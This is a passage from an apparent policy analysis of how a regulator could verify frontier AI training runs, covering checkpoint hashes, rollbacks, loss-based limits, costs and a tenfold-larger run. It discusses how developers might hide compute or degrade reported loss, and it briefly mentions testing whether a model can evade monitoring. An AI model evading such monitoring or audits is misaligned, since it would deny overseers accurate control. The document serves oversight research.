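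Rules should therefore refer to completed work. A regulator can use dated records to check whether a developer reported within two days of passing 10^25 FLOP, whereas a rule to report at the halfway point lets the developer decide where halfway is. A pause is also easier to define this way, as a promise not to run any step after a named checkpoint before a certain date.

### Restarts and rollbacks

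At the rate of interruptions Meta recorded, this run would stop about 650 times. Each time, the developer would go back to the last saved checkpoint and repeat an average of 50 steps, so accurate records would show about 32,000 steps (3 per cent of the run) twice.

The duplicates are harmless if training is exactly repeatable, because both attempts at a step produce the same hash. Otherwise the two attempts differ slightly, and the regulator has to establish which one the run continued from and whether the difference is within the tolerance. Exact repeatability would avoid these questions and make the re-runs stricter.

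Deliberate rollbacks cause more trouble. Suppose that on day 50 the loss jumps, and engineers trace the problem to a faulty batch of data. They return to a checkpoint 20,000 steps earlier, remove the batch, reduce the size of the updates and continue. The rollback discards a day and a half of work, worth about $2 million. The dataset and settings also no longer match the hashes the developer committed to before the run.

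The rules must allow developers to restart from an earlier checkpoint with new data and settings, or honest developers will break them. Before restarting, the developer could add a dated amendment that identifies the checkpoint, gives the reason, and includes hashes of the new data and settings. It would leave the discarded steps in the chain and keep the last checkpoint from them, so the record would branch at the point where training restarted.

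A developer could also hide training by claiming to have abandoned a branch while continuing it elsewhere. The regulator can look for chip-hours that no declared job explains and check that the final model descends from the declared checkpoints. Frequent rollbacks might justify more sampling, but they are not evidence of cheating on their own, since a new architecture or kind of chip could easily cause them.

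### Loss as a measure of progress

Instead of counting steps, a regulator could measure how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, proposed that companies compare their models this way. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI measures the loss on private code kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7, and had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, by the time OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim,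 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with an essay that named no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. Dated checkpoint hashes and chip-hour accounts could have supported this claim about progress, as well as Anthropic's claim about its delay.

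In the imagined run, the regulator would measure the loss each week on the same secret text. It could choose text written after the developer had committed to its dataset, so that none of it could be in the training data. Testing a checkpoint on 10 million tokens would take fewer than six chip-hours. The checkpoint must match a hash sent earlier, which prevents the developer from submitting a specially weakened copy. If the weekly loss curve showed a sudden break, the regulator would have reason to look for a swapped checkpoint or an unreported change of data.

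Comparing loss between companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90 per token with four characters to a token, and another has 0.75 with three. The second model has the lower loss per token but the higher loss per character, at 0.25 against 0.225. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this particular problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

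Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. A company facing a limit on loss would want its reported loss to make the model look worse than it is. In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan argued that changes to training could worsen the loss at almost no cost without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a developer training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any test that included one, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this at once, but to catch subtler versions they would have to read the training code, inspect the data and perhaps train the model briefly to recover abilities that the developer had suppressed. Larsen and colleagues add that it may be unclear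 what counts as manipulation, for example if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once.

The hashes and re-runs would show the regulator which program and data had produced the checkpoint, but not whether an unusual training recipe was a trick or a genuine improvement.

Faisal reports a comparison by Kaplan that shows how much models can gain after pre-training with almost no change in loss. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests:

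| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". He also worried that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers a potentially riskier way to improve capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. This suggests that loss can miss much of the progress between models. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits its held-out text set is small.

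Ivanov measured the same effect in models whose weights anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

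Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, but Pachocki's proposal includes no such adjudicator. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's ability, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research, with auditors inside the companies to check the figures. For confirming only that a run is as far along as the developer says, loss is a useful cross-check on the step count but would be a poor replacement for it.

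### At the end

When pre-training stops, the developer sends the hash of the final checkpoint and the regulator signs the last link in the chain. The regulator then draws its last samples, counts the weights and multiplies that count by the number of tokens. The result, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, should agree with the chip-hours spent on declared steps.

The regulator should keep the record open after pre-training ends, because the developer will put the model through reinforcement learning before releasing it. Re-runs are less informative at that stage, but the regulator can continue to collect dated checkpoints and chip-hour counts. Before release, it can check that the finished model's hash matches the last entry in the record. The results of the tests from the final week of pre-training would be ready long before then, so they should not delay the release.

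### The budget

The table gives the cost of the whole plan. The calculated figures use a price of $3.40 per chip-hour, and the storage figure scales up the annual cost that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give for 81 terabytes. The tap costs are Cankaya's percentages of the value of a data centre worth about $760 million, based on $9.3 billion for 200,000 chips.

| Item | Cost | Published or calculated here | Who pays | Delay to the run |
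|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Published | Developer | 1–6 days (calculated) |
| Weights from the last 100 steps (810 GB each, 81 TB in all) | About $50,000 a year | Published | Developer | None |
| One full checkpoint in ten, kept for two weeks (900 TB) | About $140,000 | Calculated | Developer | None if saved in the background |
| Memorisation tests | $1.3 million | Calculated from a published 1.3% of compute | Regulator | None |
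| Re-running 1% of the stretches | $1.0 million | Calculated | Regulator | None |
| Idle time on the trusted cluster | $0.8 million | Calculated | Regulator | None |
| Taps on the storage network | $2.3–3.8 million, once | Calculated from a published 0.3–0.5% | Developer | Weeks or months of installation beforehand |
| Five staff for six months | $0.75 million | Assumed, at $300,000 a year each | Regulator | None |
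| **Total** | **$8–16 million** | Mostly calculated | | **1–6 days** |

The total is 8 to 16 per cent of the run's cost. The range of 2 to 10 per cent from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is lower because it covers only the developer's overhead, not staff, taps or a trusted cluster. The staff figure is a guess, and the table omits the cost of guards and chip inspections because Shavit estimated the number of inspectors needed but not their cost.

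A domestic regulator could cut the cost to about $4 million by accepting small differences between the original and re-run results and relying on legal penalties instead of taps. Most of that would pay for the trusted cluster, which would otherwise be idle about a quarter of the time and could serve several developers. Regulators could also recover their share through a levy on developers, as some financial regulators do with the firms they supervise.

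Storing more checkpoints looks worth the extra money. If the regulator re-runs ten long stretches, it has only a 40 per cent chance of exposing a developer that falsified 5 per cent of the run. If the developer kept every 100-step checkpoint for two weeks instead of one in ten, the regulator could re-run 97 short stretches with the same compute and raise the chance to 99 per cent. The storage would cost about $1.4 million instead of $140,000.

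### Ten times larger

Now suppose the developer spends $1 billion on a run of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, using 163,840 chips for the same 75 days. If the numbers of weights and tokens each grow by a factor of about 3.2, the model has 1.3 trillion weights. One copy then takes up 2.6 terabytes, and copies from 100 steps take up about 260 terabytes. Storing one checkpoint in ten still costs well under a million dollars.

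The items that depend on compute or on the size of the data centre grow tenfold. Repeatable training would cost $16 million to $82 million, the trusted cluster about $31 million and the taps $23 million to $38 million. With twice the staff, the total is roughly $70 million to $150 million, or 7 to 15 per cent of the cost of the run, so verification does not become much cheaper relative to the run. The estimate for repeatable training is also a large extrapolation from measurements on eight chips.

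The regulator can save money by re-running shorter stretches, but it will need more of them for a larger run, because a legal threshold is a fixed amount of compute and therefore a smaller share of that run. A developer that hid 10^25 FLOP would have to falsify about 26 per cent of the smaller run, and ten random samples would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. In the larger run the same amount is 2.6 per cent, and ten samples would have only a 23 per cent chance. The regulator would need about 113 samples for a 95 per cent chance.

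Ten times as many chips would probably fail ten times as often, interrupting the run about every 17 minutes. A developer that lost ten minutes of work each time would make little progress, so it would have to save the run more often or replace failed chips without stopping. Either way, the regulator would also have many more events to reconcile in the records.

Accounting for the chip-hours would be the hardest part. If 10 per cent of the larger cluster's chip-hours went unexplained, they could have supplied 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the entire smaller run. To keep the unexplained computation below the European threshold, the regulator would have to account for nearly 98 per cent of the larger cluster's chip-hours, but only about 76 per cent of the smaller cluster's.
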